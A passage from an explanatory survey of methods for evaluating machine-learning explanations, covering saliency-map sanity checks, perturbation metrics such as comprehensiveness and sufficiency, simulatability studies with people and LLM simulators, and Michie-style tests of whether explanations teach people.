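The researchers then asked 240 people which properties mattered to the model. One group saw only 50 pictures, sorted into five columns by the model's score. A second saw concepts that an algorithm had extracted from the network, illustrated with example images. A third saw counterfactuals, versions of a picture redrawn to raise or lower the model's score. People who saw the concepts did worse than people who saw the sorted pictures. People who saw the counterfactuals did about as well overall as those who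 saw the sorted pictures, although they identified some properties more accurately. The sorted pictures left room for improvement, because people in an earlier study had struggled to find both the colour and the shape biases with them.

### Functions with known descriptions

Researchers can nearly close the gap between the rule and the model by writing the function themselves. *FIND* (Schwettmann, Rott Shaham and colleagues, 2023) contains more than 2,000 such functions, which do arithmetic, change text or associate words. One returns a country's capital, or "undefined" if the country is in South America. An AI system has to describe what each function does by running it on inputs of its choice, without reading the code.

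For arithmetic and text functions, the system writes code as well as a description, and the benchmark compares the code's outputs with the real function's. To score the description, the benchmark has a language model read it and pick which of three input-output examples fits. Random guessing would be right a third of the time.

The best system used GPT-4, which newer models have since overtaken, and failed to describe 48% of the functions adequately. It often identified the general behaviour but missed a small exception. On functions that change text, it scored 82% when the language model marked its descriptions but only 23% when its code had to reproduce the outputs exactly. Vague descriptions pass the first test more easily. When a function has an exception, such as South America, only two of the ten test items cover it, so a description that missed it could still get eight right.

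Even here, the correct description is sometimes an approximation. The word functions are a language model, Vicuna-13B, instructed to follow a rule, so the researchers had to check that it did. Its average score was 0.85 for words that people had linked to the concept and 0.08 for unrelated words. A component of a trained network may also have no short description, whereas every function in the benchmark has one because somebody built the function from it.

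### Scrambling the weights

Researchers can also test explanations of ordinary models without knowing any rule. An explanation of what a model has learned should change if the learning disappears. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) replaced a network's weights with random numbers, one layer at a time from the output back to the input, and compared the heat maps before and after. In a second test, they shuffled the training labels, trained a network until it had memorised them, and compared its maps with those of a network trained on the real labels.

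Two methods passed, Grad-CAM and the plain gradient, which shows how much the output would change if each pixel changed slightly. Guided backpropagation, a variant of the gradient that drops negative values on the way back through the network, failed because its maps hardly changed even when every weight was random. The maps looked much like the output of an edge detector, a simple program that traces outlines without a trained model. On a chest X-ray, such a map might trace the ribs and lungs neatly regardless of what the classifier had learned.

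For two other methods, the maps were similar if the researchers ignored the signs when comparing them and unrelated if they kept the signs. The signs show whether a pixel counted for or against the prediction. They changed almost at once when the researchers began scrambling layers, while the outline of a bird was still visible after several layers had been scrambled.

The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) describes the test as a necessary condition for any explanation method. Passing it is not sufficient, because a method that drew random dots would produce a different map every time and pass. *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (Binder, Weber and colleagues, 2022) shows mathematically that uninformative noise gets close to the best possible result when SSIM is the measure. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) still draws a stronger conclusion,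 treating low similarity after scrambling as evidence that the highlighted regions "are indeed what the model sees".

Developers can also modify a method so that it passes. *A Simple Saliency Method That Passes the Sanity Checks* (2019) modified two existing methods this way, using the gradients for all labels instead of only the chosen one. The change may also have improved the maps, but passing the test doesn't prove that.

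Binder and colleagues argue that a failure is also hard to interpret, because even a faithful map should stay partly the same after scrambling. Suppose the early layers of a network do not respond to the surface of a lake. Later layers then cannot use the lake, whether their weights are trained or random, so a faithful map should leave it blank in both cases. Many networks also have connections that copy activity past a layer, which preserve some of the original output when that layer is scrambled. Both arguments apply best when the scrambling is partial. They are a weaker defense of guided backpropagation, whose maps stayed the same even after everything the network had learned was removed.

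However, guided backpropagation does better in other tests. When Binder and colleagues blurred parts of images and measured the effect on the output, it clearly outperformed the plain gradient. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) used images with two objects, only one of which determined the label. Guided backpropagation highlighted the relevant object, and its maps for trained and random networks looked different, so it passed. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) found that conclusions about images do not transfer directly to text. Failing the test is therefore a good reason to investigate a method, but the test is a poor way to rank methods.

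### Removing what the explanation marks

Perturbation tests change the input instead of the model. The two best-known metrics are ERASER's comprehensiveness and its companion test, sufficiency. Both use the probability the model gives to its original prediction:

comprehensiveness = probability with the full input − probability without the marked part

sufficiency = probability with the full input − probability with only the marked part

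Suppose a classifier gives a film review a 0.90 probability of being negative, and an explanation marks "dull" and "overlong". Removing these words lowers the probability to 0.30, so comprehensiveness is 0.60. Keeping only these words gives a probability of 0.85, so sufficiency is 0.05. A good explanation has high comprehensiveness and, despite the name, low sufficiency. If the explanation had marked "the" and "film" instead, removing them might have lowered the probability only to 0.88, for a comprehensiveness of 0.02.

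These metrics would give the marker map a higher score than the lung map for the faulty X-ray classifier. But they can score an explanation too low when the input contains the same evidence more than once. If the review also called the film "boring", removing "dull" might barely change the prediction, even though the model had used that word.

More seriously, a review with missing words or an X-ray with a grey square on it may look like nothing in the training data. The model's confidence may then fall because the input is strange, not because something important is missing. Binder and colleagues used blurred patches to keep their images more natural. Researchers can also retrain the model on inputs without the marked parts, but the result describes a different model.

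Large language models make the results still harder to interpret. Herrewijnen and colleagues note that the models may refuse to answer a garbled prompt, or change their answer because a comma is missing. They can also give different answers to the same prompt. Some continue to predict the sentiment of a text after researchers have removed every word that expresses it, apparently by relying on what they learned in training. Herrewijnen and colleagues consider perturbation tests unsuitable for judging language models' explanations of their own answers. But they accept that an unchanged answer can show that an explanation was wrong, because the words it identified as important made no difference.

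Careful edits avoid some of these problems. Karvonen and colleagues describe a case in which the language model Gemma 3 misread a line of code and gave a function's output range as 2 to 9 instead of 2 to 11. The function's two parameters had the misleading names "max" and "min". The model made the mistake in 26 of 30 attempts with those names, but in only 1 of 30 after the researchers renamed them "a" and "b". The edited code was ordinary, and the repeated attempts allowed for random variation. However, someone has to think of the right edit. Karvonen and colleagues use another AI model for this, which costs about one or two dollars per investigation.

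### Why the criteria disagree

Even with natural inputs, different perturbation metrics can favour different explanations. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) proves this with a small example. A model uses four features, A to D, and gives its prediction a probability of 1 when all are present. Removing a single feature lowers the probability by 0.60 for A, 0.15 for B, 0.10 for C and 0.05 for D. When only two features are left, the probability is 0.05 for A and B, 0.35 for B and C, 0.30 for C and D, and 0.25 for A and D.

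The example also uses a third metric, infidelity. An explanation's weights imply how much the output should change when a feature changes, and infidelity is the average squared difference between the implied change and the real one:

infidelity = average of (implied change − actual change)²

Here are the scores of three explanations, each of which marks its two highest-weighted features.

| Weights for A, B, C, D | Marked features | Infidelity (lower is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
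|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60, 0.15, 0.10, 0.05 | A and B | **0** | 0.95 | 0.70 |
| 0.10, 0.20, 0.15, 0.05 | B and C | 0.064 | **0.65** | 0.75 |
| 0.10, 0.05, 0.20, 0.15 | C and D | 0.070 | 0.70 | **0.95** |

A different explanation scores best on each metric. The first explanation gives the exact effect of removing each feature alone, so its infidelity is zero. But A and B have almost no effect without the other two features, so this explanation has the worst sufficiency. Shanklin and colleagues built the example to produce such reversals, so it shows that they are possible, not how common they are. The conflicting results for guided backpropagation suggest that rankings also change with the test in practice.

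Each of the three metrics tests a different claim about the highlighted features, so Shanklin and colleagues do not conclude that two of them are mistaken. The claim might be that the prediction depends on the features, that they are enough to produce it, or that changing each one would have a certain effect. Highlighting alone does not specify which claim is meant, and the general demand for faithfulness does not determine which to test. Shanklin and colleagues therefore want evaluators to choose a metric based on what the explanation is for, and to justify the choice.

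US lenders must tell rejected applicants the main reasons for the decision, and researchers at Wells Fargo have proposed a way to select them. Their method compares the applicant with an approved one and divides the difference in their risk scores among the possible reasons. Suppose a short credit history and heavy use of available credit together add 4 points of risk, but neither adds any alone. Late payments add 3 points and recent credit inquiries add 2.5. The method assigns 2 of the 4 points to each factor, so a notice with room for two reasons lists late payments and inquiries. Yet correcting either the short history or the heavy credit use would remove all 4 points, more than correcting either of the listed reasons. If the lender had recorded the applicant's credit use wrongly, the notice would give the applicant no reason to check it.

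The notice divides responsibility fairly but is less useful to someone trying to correct an error or improve their application. The law's purposes do not fully settle whether fairness or usefulness matters more, and Shanklin and colleagues leave that question open. Their approach helps evaluators choose between metrics, but unnatural inputs can still distort any metric that compares altered inputs.

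### What the tests reveal about comprehensibility

Scrambling and perturbation tests do not involve a reader. A list of 500 weights could have an infidelity of zero and still be useless to a doctor, and a speckled gradient map can pass the scrambling test even though few people could make sense of it. Dembinsky and colleagues therefore recommend testing comprehensibility with people and testing faithfulness separately.

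Planted shortcuts and known rules are more useful for this purpose, because researchers know what a reader should conclude and can ask whether they did. In *"Trust Junk" Leads to Unjustified Support for Highly Discriminatory Predictive Models*, Correll, Havens and Nourani (2026) used a model that follows a single rule, predicting that Black men will fail the bar exam for lawyers and everyone else will pass. Each of 83 participants saw the model's predictions for eight candidates. One group saw little besides the candidates' profiles, another also saw statistics about the model's accuracy, and a third saw both of these plus charts of each candidate's scores and short profiles of similar people. All the information was accurate, but none of it stated the rule.

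No participant fully identified the rule, and only three came close to identifying part of it. In the group with the least information, 12 of 28 people noticed a problem with race or gender, a higher share than in the other two groups. People who saw everything agreed with the model 82.6% of the time, compared with 69.5% for the rest, and trusted it more than the group that saw the least did.

The experiment by Correll and colleagues shows that accurate but irrelevant details can increase trust without increasing understanding. One of those details was the model's accuracy of 93.7%, which is lower than the 94.8% it would have reached by predicting that every candidate would pass. The experiment does not show that people would overlook the rule in a good explanation, because Correll and colleagues deliberately left out the scores that would have shown which features the model used.

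## Predicting the model from its explanation

Correll and colleagues knew that their participants had missed the rule because the researchers had written it. Nobody knows the rule in an ordinary trained model, but researchers can still ask people to predict its output, then run it and check their predictions. Simulatability tests therefore need no ground-truth explanation. In the X-ray example, the hospital group could show a radiologist a healthy lung with a marker in the corner, ask what the classifier will output, and check the answer in seconds. The radiologist has to predict the classifier's output, which is a different task from diagnosing the patient.

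### New inputs, altered inputs and the baseline

The test has two versions. In forward simulation, people study some inputs along with the model's outputs and explanations, then predict its outputs on new inputs. In counterfactual simulation, they see one input, the model's output and an explanation, then predict the output for an altered version of that input, such as the same X-ray with the marker cropped out.

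In forward tests, participants should not see explanations of the new inputs, because an explanation can reveal the model's output. LIME, for example, displays the model's predicted probability, which lets people predict the output without learning anything about how the model works.

People can also score well by giving the right answer instead of predicting the model's. If the classifier is right 90% of the time, a radiologist who ignores the heat maps and diagnoses every patient correctly will match 90% of its outputs. Researchers can prevent this by choosing a test set in which the model gets half the items wrong, so that someone who always gives the right answer scores only 50%.

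Even with these precautions, a score means little without a no-explanation baseline. Some researchers divide the gain over that baseline by the largest gain possible, which gives the normalised gain:

normalised gain = (accuracy with explanations − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

Others report the ratio of the two accuracies. Suppose radiologists predict the classifier's outputs on two sets of X-rays, one harder than the other.

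| X-rays | Accuracy without heat maps | Accuracy with heat maps | Gain | Normalised gain | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harder set | 60% | 75% | 15 points | 37.5% | 1.25 |
| Easier set | 90% | 95% | 5 points | 50% | 1.06 |

The heat maps look more useful on the harder set when measured by the gain or the ratio, but more useful on the easier set when measured by the normalised gain. The normalised gain also becomes unstable when the baseline is close to 100%, because a few extra correct predictions can change it a lot.

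### Early experiments with people

Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, ran the first experiments to combine all these precautions. They recruited 32 undergraduates who had taken a course in computer science or statistics. One model classified film reviews as positive or negative, and another predicted from census records whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year. In the forward test, participants studied 16 examples with the model's outputs and predicted its outputs on up to 32 new inputs. They then studied the same 16 examples with explanations and predicted the outputs on the same new inputs again.

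The study covered four explanation methods and a combination of all four. LIME raised accuracy on the census data by 11 percentage points, from about 71%. Prototype explanations, which show a similar example that the model has learned from, raised accuracy on altered inputs by 9.5 points, from about 63%. No other change was statistically significant, even for the combination. The margins of error were mostly between 8 and 13 points, so the study could easily have missed useful effects. The two positive results are also tentative, because about one of the study's 20 overlapping comparisons would probably look significant by chance.

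Predicting the model's output on an altered input is hard when the explanation no longer applies. For example, the method Anchor explained a review's positive classification by a single condition, the presence of the word "bittersweet". The altered review replaced that word with "teary", so readers could not tell from the explanation what the model would do.

Participants also rated from 1 to 7 how well each explanation showed the reasons for an output. These ratings did not predict whether participants would correctly guess the model's output for the altered input. Prototype explanations had the lowest average rating on the census data, although they were the only ones that clearly helped with altered inputs.

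Colin, Fel and colleagues (2022), in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, criticised this design because everyone made predictions first without explanations and then with them, so practice could account for some of the improvement. They gathered data from 1,150 people on Mechanical Turk and assigned each to one condition. The three main experiments included the 723 people who passed the screening. In each of three sessions, participants studied five images with the classifier's outputs, with or without heat maps, then predicted its outputs on seven new images without heat maps. They could look back at the examples, so the test depended less on memory.

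One classifier had learned to rely on the background, such as snow, to distinguish huskies from wolves. Another sorted leaves from two plant families that few participants would know. The third often confused kit foxes with red foxes. The table shows the ratio of accuracy with heat maps to accuracy without them, averaged over the sessions. Bold marks statistically significant improvements.

| Heat map | Huskies and wolves | Leaves | Foxes |
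|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | **1.34** | 1.10 | 0.90 |
| Occlusion | **1.22** | 1.10 | 0.92 |
| SmoothGrad | **1.20** | **1.13** | 0.93 |
| Integrated gradients | 1.15 | **1.11** | 0.98 |
| Plain gradient | 1.06 | **1.13** | 1.00 |
| Gradient times input | 1.06 | 1.05 | 0.95 |
| Map unrelated to the classifier | 0.95 | 1.02 | 0.94 |

The unrelated map was a control to check whether heat maps helped only by making people look at the images more carefully. It did not help. On the huskies and wolves, people without heat maps correctly predicted 56% to 66% of the outputs, and people with Grad-CAM correctly predicted 78% to 86%. None of the heat maps helped with the foxes.

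Colin and colleagues also scored each method with a deletion test of faithfulness, similar to comprehensiveness. High scores did not go with usefulness to people. On the husky and leaf datasets, the methods that helped people least were among the highest scoring. Six methods and two datasets are too few to conclude that faithfulness makes explanations less useful, but the result is a good reason not to choose a method for people by its deletion score alone.

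The researchers suspect that heat maps failed on the foxes because they show which parts of an image the classifier used, but not which features of those parts mattered. A highlighted ear, for example, could mean that the classifier responded to a pointed shape or to a broad base. To test this, the researchers measured how similar the highlighted regions of the two classes looked. Heat maps were less useful when the regions looked more alike, and the regions were very similar for the foxes.

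### Precision and generality of written explanations

In *Do Models Explain Themselves?*, Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2023) adapted the counterfactual test to explanations in ordinary language. Suppose a model answers that eagles can fly because all birds can fly. A reader would expect it to answer that penguins can fly too. If it answers that they cannot, the explanation has misled the reader about how the model answers questions.

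To test an explanation, the researchers have language models write related questions, ten for each yes-or-no question in their main dataset. Annotators then decide whether the explanation implies an answer to each one. They may use common sense to fill gaps. For example, "omnivores can use chopsticks" implies that pigs can, because pigs are omnivores, but "omnivores can eat meat" implies nothing about chopsticks. The researchers discard the questions that the explanation does not settle, put the rest to the model, and calculate two scores:

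precision = share of the remaining questions that the model answers as the reader expected

generality = 1 − average similarity between pairs of remaining questions

If an explanation implies an answer to six of the ten questions and the model gives that answer to five of them, precision is 5/6, or 0.83. Generality would be low if all six questions were about pork dishes, and higher if they covered many kinds of food. The two scores were almost uncorrelated, so an explanation that applied to a wide range of questions was no more likely to predict the model's answers correctly.

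In one of the paper's examples, GPT-4 said that it is hard to get a BLT sandwich in Casablanca because people in Morocco, a Muslim-majority country, do not commonly eat pork. It then said that pork belly is not hard to find there.

Precision on the yes-or-no questions was between 77% and 84% for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. To check the test, the researchers made a model justify the answer it had rejected. Precision fell from 83% to 38%, so the test can detect very bad explanations. However, it has no baseline in which readers see no explanation. Guessing would be right about half the time, and a reader who saw only the model's first answer might do considerably better than that. It is therefore unclear how much of the roughly 80% precision is due to the explanations.

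Chen and colleagues also asked people to rate how plausible the explanations were. The correlation between plausibility and precision was about 0.02. Different annotators' plausibility ratings correlated at about 0.38, so disagreement between annotators does not explain why plausibility and precision were almost uncorrelated. The researchers warn that training models to produce explanations people approve of may not make the explanations more precise.

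Both scores are harder to define for tasks such as summarising, which have many acceptable outputs. *Counterfactual Simulatability of LLM Explanations for Generation Tasks* (2025) lets the reader infer a set of possible outputs instead of a single one. Precision is then the share of altered inputs for which the model's real output is in that set. In practice, the method checks whether the output contains the pieces of information the reader expected.

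### More confident, but hardly more accurate

In January 2026, Hong and Roth's *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* added the missing baseline, people's predictions before they see the explanation. The study used StrategyQA, a set of 2,780 yes-or-no questions, such as whether Aristotle used a laptop, that require several facts to answer. Twenty-eight volunteers saw a question, GPT-4's answer and an altered question, and predicted GPT-4's answer to the altered one. They then saw GPT-4's explanation of its first answer and predicted again. The instructions were to predict GPT-4's answer rather than give their own.

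There were 50 original questions, each with seven alterations. Language models wrote three of the alterations freely, and the other four followed fixed patterns.

| Altered question | Accuracy without explanation | Accuracy with explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Related question by GPT-3.5 | 56% | 54% |
| Related question by GPT-4 | 46% | 47% |
| Related question by Llama 3.3 | 58% | 58% |
| Reverses an assumption ("if there were no king but a president") | 36% | 40% |
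| Adds background facts | 76% | 82% |
| Replaces a key term ("car" with "sports car") | 76% | 80% |
| Changes a quantity ("all birds" to "some birds") | 82% | 84% |
| Overall | 61.4% | 63.4% |

Explanations raised people's accuracy by only two percentage points overall, while their average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale. Some of the increase in confidence may come from seeing the same question twice. The accuracy gain was small, and absent or negative for two of the seven alterations, so the abstract's claim that explanations consistently improved people's accuracy is too strong.

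The volunteers also wrote down their reasons. Explanations helped when they stated a criterion that applied directly to the altered question. In other cases the explanation added nothing because people had already guessed correctly that the model would give the same answer. Sometimes a persuasive detail led people away from a correct prediction. One explanation compared mail carriers with people in more dangerous jobs, and a volunteer inferred that the model would call police work dangerous.

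Hong and Roth then gave the test to two LLM simulators, language models that predict another model's outputs in place of a person. Explanations raised the weaker simulator's accuracy by about 0.30 and the stronger one's by about 0.15. The stronger simulator had less room to improve because it predicted more answers correctly without explanations. Unlike the volunteers, the simulators seem to have been free to decline to answer. Without explanations, the weaker one was right on only 40.5% of the questions with added background facts, less than it would have scored by guessing yes or no. Part of its gain may therefore come from answering more often when it had explanations.

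Even the smaller of these gains is more than seven times the volunteers' gain. The simulator's yes-or-no predictions matched the volunteers' only about 60% of the time, when random guessing would match 50% of the time. Chen and colleagues found closer agreement, with GPT-4 agreeing with human annotators about as well as the annotators agreed with each other. But their annotators judged what an explanation implied, which is closer to a logic exercise than to predicting what a model will do.

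### Does it have to be the model's own explanation?

Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, ran a much larger test using only LLM simulators. They tested 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, all of which newer models have since overtaken. Each model made binary decisions about cases from seven datasets, such as whether a patient has heart disease, and explained them. As altered inputs, the researchers used other cases from the same dataset that differed in at most two features, such as age and type of chest pain. This gave 7,000 pairs. Five language models then predicted the tested model's answer to the second case in each pair, with and without seeing its explanation for the first.

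Explanations improved the predictions for all 18 models, by between 3.8 and 10.8 percentage points. The normalised gain was between 11% and 37%. It varied by subject, from an average of 6% on moral dilemmas to 43% on diabetes.

All five simulators predicted wrongly for between 5% and 15% of explanations, depending on the model. In one moral dilemma, a car could continue straight and kill four men or swerve and kill four women. GPT-5.2 chose to continue, citing the principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it chose to swerve.

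Models do not always give the same answer to the same question, which limits how well anyone can predict them. Mayne and colleagues estimated this limit for Qwen3-32B by running it many times. A predictor that always chose the model's most likely answer would have a normalised gain of 78%, while the real simulators had 36%. Randomness therefore accounts for less than half of the simulators' shortfall from 100%.

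Mayne and colleagues also replaced each explanation with one by a model from a different family that had given the same answer. The model's own explanations did better for every family, with an average normalised gain of 30% to 36%, compared with 28% to 33% for the replacements. They take this as evidence that models have some knowledge of themselves that outside observers lack. But the replacements still achieved about nine-tenths of the gain, so another model could have written most of what helped the simulators. The explanations may still be true, since models with similar training may decide in similar ways, but a large gain is weak evidence of self-knowledge.

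*Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (Hong and Roth, June 2026) used the same kind of test to compare written explanations with feature attributions. Three small open models answered questions about Wikipedia passages. GPT-5-mini then predicted each model's answer to another question about the same passage, after seeing its first answer and either an explanation of it or no explanation. Hong and Roth turned the attributions into sentences GPT-5-mini could read, such as a statement that the model relied mainly on a certain part of the passage. The table shows how many more answers GPT-5-mini predicted exactly with an explanation than without one.

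| Explanation | Gain, lowest to highest of the three models |
|---|---|
| Step-by-step reasoning before the answer | 18.4 to 24.0 points |
| Most influential sentence in the passage | 9.9 to 16.9 points |
| Most influential sentence and its most influential words | 8.1 to 8.9 points |
| Justification written after the answer | 2.8 to 4.5 points |
| Influential text, rewritten fluently by another model | 1.7 to 2.4 points |
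| Most influential word | −1.1 to 0.6 points |

Single words barely helped without their context, and fluent rewriting removed most of the benefit of quoting the sentence. Step-by-step reasoning helped most, although in their January study it had done no better than justifications written afterwards. The new test may favour it because the two questions share a passage. In one example, a model's reasoning included the fact that the passage mentioned an Office of Western Medicine but no Office of Eastern Medicine. GPT-5-mini then correctly predicted that the model would decline to say when the Eastern office was founded. That fact about the passage would help predict any competent model's answer.

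Hong and Roth used one model's reasoning to predict another's answers. Llama 3's reasoning improved predictions of its own answers by 24.0 points and predictions of the other two models' answers by an average of 18.2 points. They conclude that most of the benefit comes from information about the task, and a smaller part from information about the particular model.

### Simulators that ignore the explanation

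LLM simulators are popular because they are cheap. Colin and colleagues put the cost of testing one method on one dataset with people at about $50. Poché, Jacovi and colleagues (2025), in *ConSim*, ran 24,560 experimental settings with GPT-4o-mini for about $7. (Researchers also use simulators to score descriptions of a model's internal features.)

ConSim tests concept explanations of text classifiers. The simulator first reads a description of the task and a list of the concepts that matter for each class. It then sees examples with the classifier's outputs and the concepts behind each one, and predicts the outputs on new texts without explanations. Accuracies from different datasets and classifiers are not comparable, so the researchers rank the explanation methods within each setting and combine the rankings with a voting rule. Non-negative matrix factorisation, which breaks a network's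 activity into parts that only add together, ranked highest. Poché and colleagues present the simulators as a way to decide which methods are worth testing with people, not as a replacement for such studies.

*Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (Poché, Jourdan and colleagues, September 2026) is a replication by an overlapping team. It reproduced the broad ranking of methods but found that the simulators largely did not need the explanations. Simulators given only the task description and the class names still scored above 0.7 on several datasets.

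A score of 0.7 is higher than it may seem, because the classifier was wrong on half of the test texts and a simulator that always gave the right answer would score only 0.5. Even a simulator that predicted all of the classifier's correct outputs would have to match at least 40% of its mistakes to reach 0.7. Balancing the test items stops a simulator from scoring well with right answers alone, but the simulator can still make the same mistakes as the classifier, since an ambiguous review, for example, might mislead both.

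Other results suggest that the simulators were mostly doing the classification task themselves. On one set of film reviews, their predictions matched the correct labels almost perfectly whatever information they received. In a test with short biographies, one method described the concept for "dentist" with words such as "teeth" and "dentistry", and another with words such as "scholarship" and "professor", but both methods scored 0.712. Telling the simulator to imitate the classifier generally made its predictions worse. Explanations did help more when the classes were easy to confuse, such as anger and annoyance.

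ConSim includes a version meant to prevent this, in which labels such as "Class 0" replace the class names. The simulator then has to learn what each label means from the examples and explanations. But an explanation can score well just by revealing those meanings. Poché and colleagues showed this by testing an explanation that gave each class a single concept named after it, such as "surgeon" for "Class 0". It contained nothing about how the classifier recognises surgeons, yet it scored higher than every real method. Hiding class names in the explanations would not fully solve the problem, since a synonym could also reveal the class.

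The researchers recommend several controls:

- include extra test items on which the classifier is wrong
- include a baseline that only leaks the labels, and distrust a ranking that it wins
- use several simulators, prefer capable ones, and report their results separately
- repeat the experiment enough times for stable scores, and report the size of each effect as well as its significance
- choose new or difficult tasks that a simulator cannot easily solve from its own knowledge

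The four simulators had at most 15 billion parameters and did not reason before answering. More capable simulators might make better use of explanations, but they would also be better at the task. Three of the four showed small gains and Llama 3.1 8B did not, which supports the advice to report results for each simulator separately.

People can take the same shortcut, so Colin and colleagues balanced the husky and fox images. They did not balance the leaf images because they did not expect their participants to know any botany.

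### Right predictions from a wrong explanation

The result of a counterfactual test also depends on who chooses the alterations and how. In the January study by Hong and Roth, people's accuracy without explanations ranged from 36% to 82% depending on the type of alteration, a far larger difference than the explanations made. A researcher who used only one type could have reported that explanations raised accuracy by six points or lowered it by two, depending on the type.

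Mayne and colleagues describe several poor ways to alter an input when testing whether readers can predict the model's answer. Changing one feature at a time cannot show whether an explanation captures how features work together. Random edits can produce nonsense, such as a medically impossible patient. Changes that go too far test what the reader knows about the model's beliefs. For example, a model might explain its answer that a hummingbird is heavier than a pea by comparing their weights. To predict whether the model thinks a pea weighs the same as a dollar bill, a reader has to know what it believes a dollar bill weighs, which the explanation does not mention.

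Using real cases, as Mayne and colleagues did, avoids nonsensical inputs but can hide errors in an explanation. Suppose an explanation says that the X-ray classifier recognises the first hospital's scanner, when it actually relies on the metal marker. If every image from that hospital has both, readers will predict the classifier perfectly on any real X-ray in the archive. They would discover the mistake only if the technicians stopped using markers or someone edited one out. Artificial alterations can separate features that always occur together, but they reintroduce the problem of unnatural inputs.

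Researchers disagree about what to call the result. Mayne and colleagues present the normalised gain as a measure of faithfulness. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* cites Hase and Bansal's work under utility (whether an explanation helps people achieve a goal) and treats faithfulness as a separate property. Hong and Roth state that an explanation can improve predictions without faithfully describing how the model decides. Utility seems the better term, given the scanner example and the success of explanations borrowed from other models.

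A low gain doesn't prove that an explanation is unfaithful either. Chen and colleagues point out that a complete list of a model's weights is perfectly faithful but hardly helps a person predict anything.

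## Teaching people with the explanation

In a teaching test, researchers give people an explanation of what a model has learned, then measure whether those people do the task better themselves. A radiologist, for example, has to diagnose the patient, whereas in a simulatability test the radiologist gets credit for predicting that the classifier will mistake a metal marker for pneumonia.

This is Donald Michie's "ultra-strong" standard, the highest of the three he proposed for machine learning in 1988. A system meets the weak criterion if its predictions improve as it receives more data. To meet the strong criterion, it must also express what it has learned as rules or in another symbolic form. The ultra-strong criterion adds that people must learn more from the system than from its training data. Muggleton, Schmid and colleagues (2018) note in *Ultra-Strong Machine Learning* that definitions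 from the 1990s tended to keep only predictive accuracy, because it was easier to measure than comprehensibility.

### A comprehension test for programs

Muggleton and colleagues measure comprehensibility by how accurately people classify new cases after studying a program and putting it away. They modelled this on school reading tests, in which children answer questions about a passage they have read. They also measure inspection time, the average time people spend studying the program before classifying the cases. The researchers expected people to spend longer on programs they understood less well, which would make inspection time an easier substitute for a full test.

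In their first experiment, 78 cognitive science students read short programs that defined family relations under the meaningless name "p". In one program, p held between X and Y if X was a parent of one of Y's parents, so p meant "grandparent". The students answered seven questions about each of four programs. Those who took longer tended to score lower, but the correlation was only −0.38, so time accounted for about 14% of the variation in scores.

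Students who worked out what p meant did much better. On the program for "ancestor", they averaged 5.75 correct answers out of seven, compared with 3.08 for students who gave p a wrong name. But the students could still see the program when the questions began, so this experiment did not strictly follow the definition.

The second experiment tested the ultra-strong criterion. The researchers disguised the grandparent relation as facts about an invented chemistry and used Metagol, a system that learns logical rules from examples, to find it. People could not find the relation from the examples, but they could apply Metagol's rule correctly. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* describes this as the first experimental demonstration of ultra-strong machine learning.

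The participants presumably all knew what a grandparent is. The relation was hard to find because the researchers had removed the familiar names, but it was easy to use once somebody stated it. A new scientific idea might be hard both to find and to use.

### Explanations that lower performance

Ai, Muggleton and colleagues (2020), in *Beneficial and Harmful Explanatory Machine Learning*, turned the comparison into a subtraction:

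explanatory effect = accuracy after a machine explanation − accuracy after examples alone

Suppose 30 trainee radiologists study a set of labelled X-rays and then diagnose 60% of new patients correctly. Another 30 study the same X-rays along with an explanation of what a classifier learned from them, and diagnose 72% correctly. The explanatory effect is 12 percentage points. If the second group had scored 55%, the effect would be −5 points, and the explanation would count as harmful.

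The researchers measured this effect with the Island Game, which has the same structure as noughts and crosses (tic-tac-toe) but looks different. Players take turns claiming nine territories, and win by holding three on the same island or three with the same resource. In earlier trials with ordinary noughts and crosses, explanations had no consistent effect, partly because many adults already played well.

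A program learned rules for winning from positions one, two or three moves from victory. The rules rely on "pairs", meaning two of a player's marks in a line whose third space is empty. To win in two moves, for example, a player should create two pairs, since the opponent can block only one, and leave the opponent with none. The researchers turned these rules into text and pictures.

Participants chose moves for 15 positions, trained on nine more, and then chose moves for rotated and flipped versions of the first 15. During training, everyone learned which moves were right, but only one group saw explanations. The main analysis covers 58 people from Mechanical Turk, 29 in each group, whose first scores were close to average.

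| Moves needed to win | Result for people who saw explanations | Ai and colleagues' account |
|---|---|---|
| One | No better than learning from examples | Applying the rule takes as much work as finding the move |
| Two | Better (p = 0.028) | The rule is short and saves looking ahead |
| Three | Worse (p = 0.005) | The rule is too long to learn in full |

Ai and colleagues explain these results with a "cognitive window", which sets one condition for learning a rule and another for applying it. They picture a learner as someone searching through all the rules that could be true. For rules with n lines, the number of possibilities is:

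possible rules = mⁿ × p^((1 + j)n)

Here m is the number of templates a line can follow, p is the number of basic concepts, and j is the largest number of conditions in a line. In the Island Game, m is 4 and both p and j are 2, so each extra line multiplies the number of possible rules by 32. Two lines allow about 1,000 rules and four lines about a million. The rule for winning in three moves has seven lines, which allow about 34 billion. If there are more possible rules than a group can search, its members learn only part of the rule, and the explanation does harm.

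A rule applies only if using it takes less mental work than solving the problem with just the basic rules of the game. The researchers estimate this work by counting the symbols someone would have to keep track of. Counting pairs saves a player from imagining the opponent's replies, but the rule for winning in one move is just to make the winning move, so it saves no work.

The evidence for the window is weaker than the evidence that explanations can do harm. Ai and colleagues estimated how many lines people could learn based on how much of the rule participants could describe in writing, then used that estimate to explain results from the same experiment. The experiment also used only one game with three kinds of position, so there were few chances to disprove the theory.

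A long rule may still be teachable in stages. *Explanatory machine learning for sequential human teaching* (Ai, Langer and colleagues, 2022) found that people understood more when they met concepts in order of increasing complexity. Some rediscovered how to divide a problem into smaller ones, and those who also saw machine explanations adapted their strategies and performed better.

### Explanations written by language models

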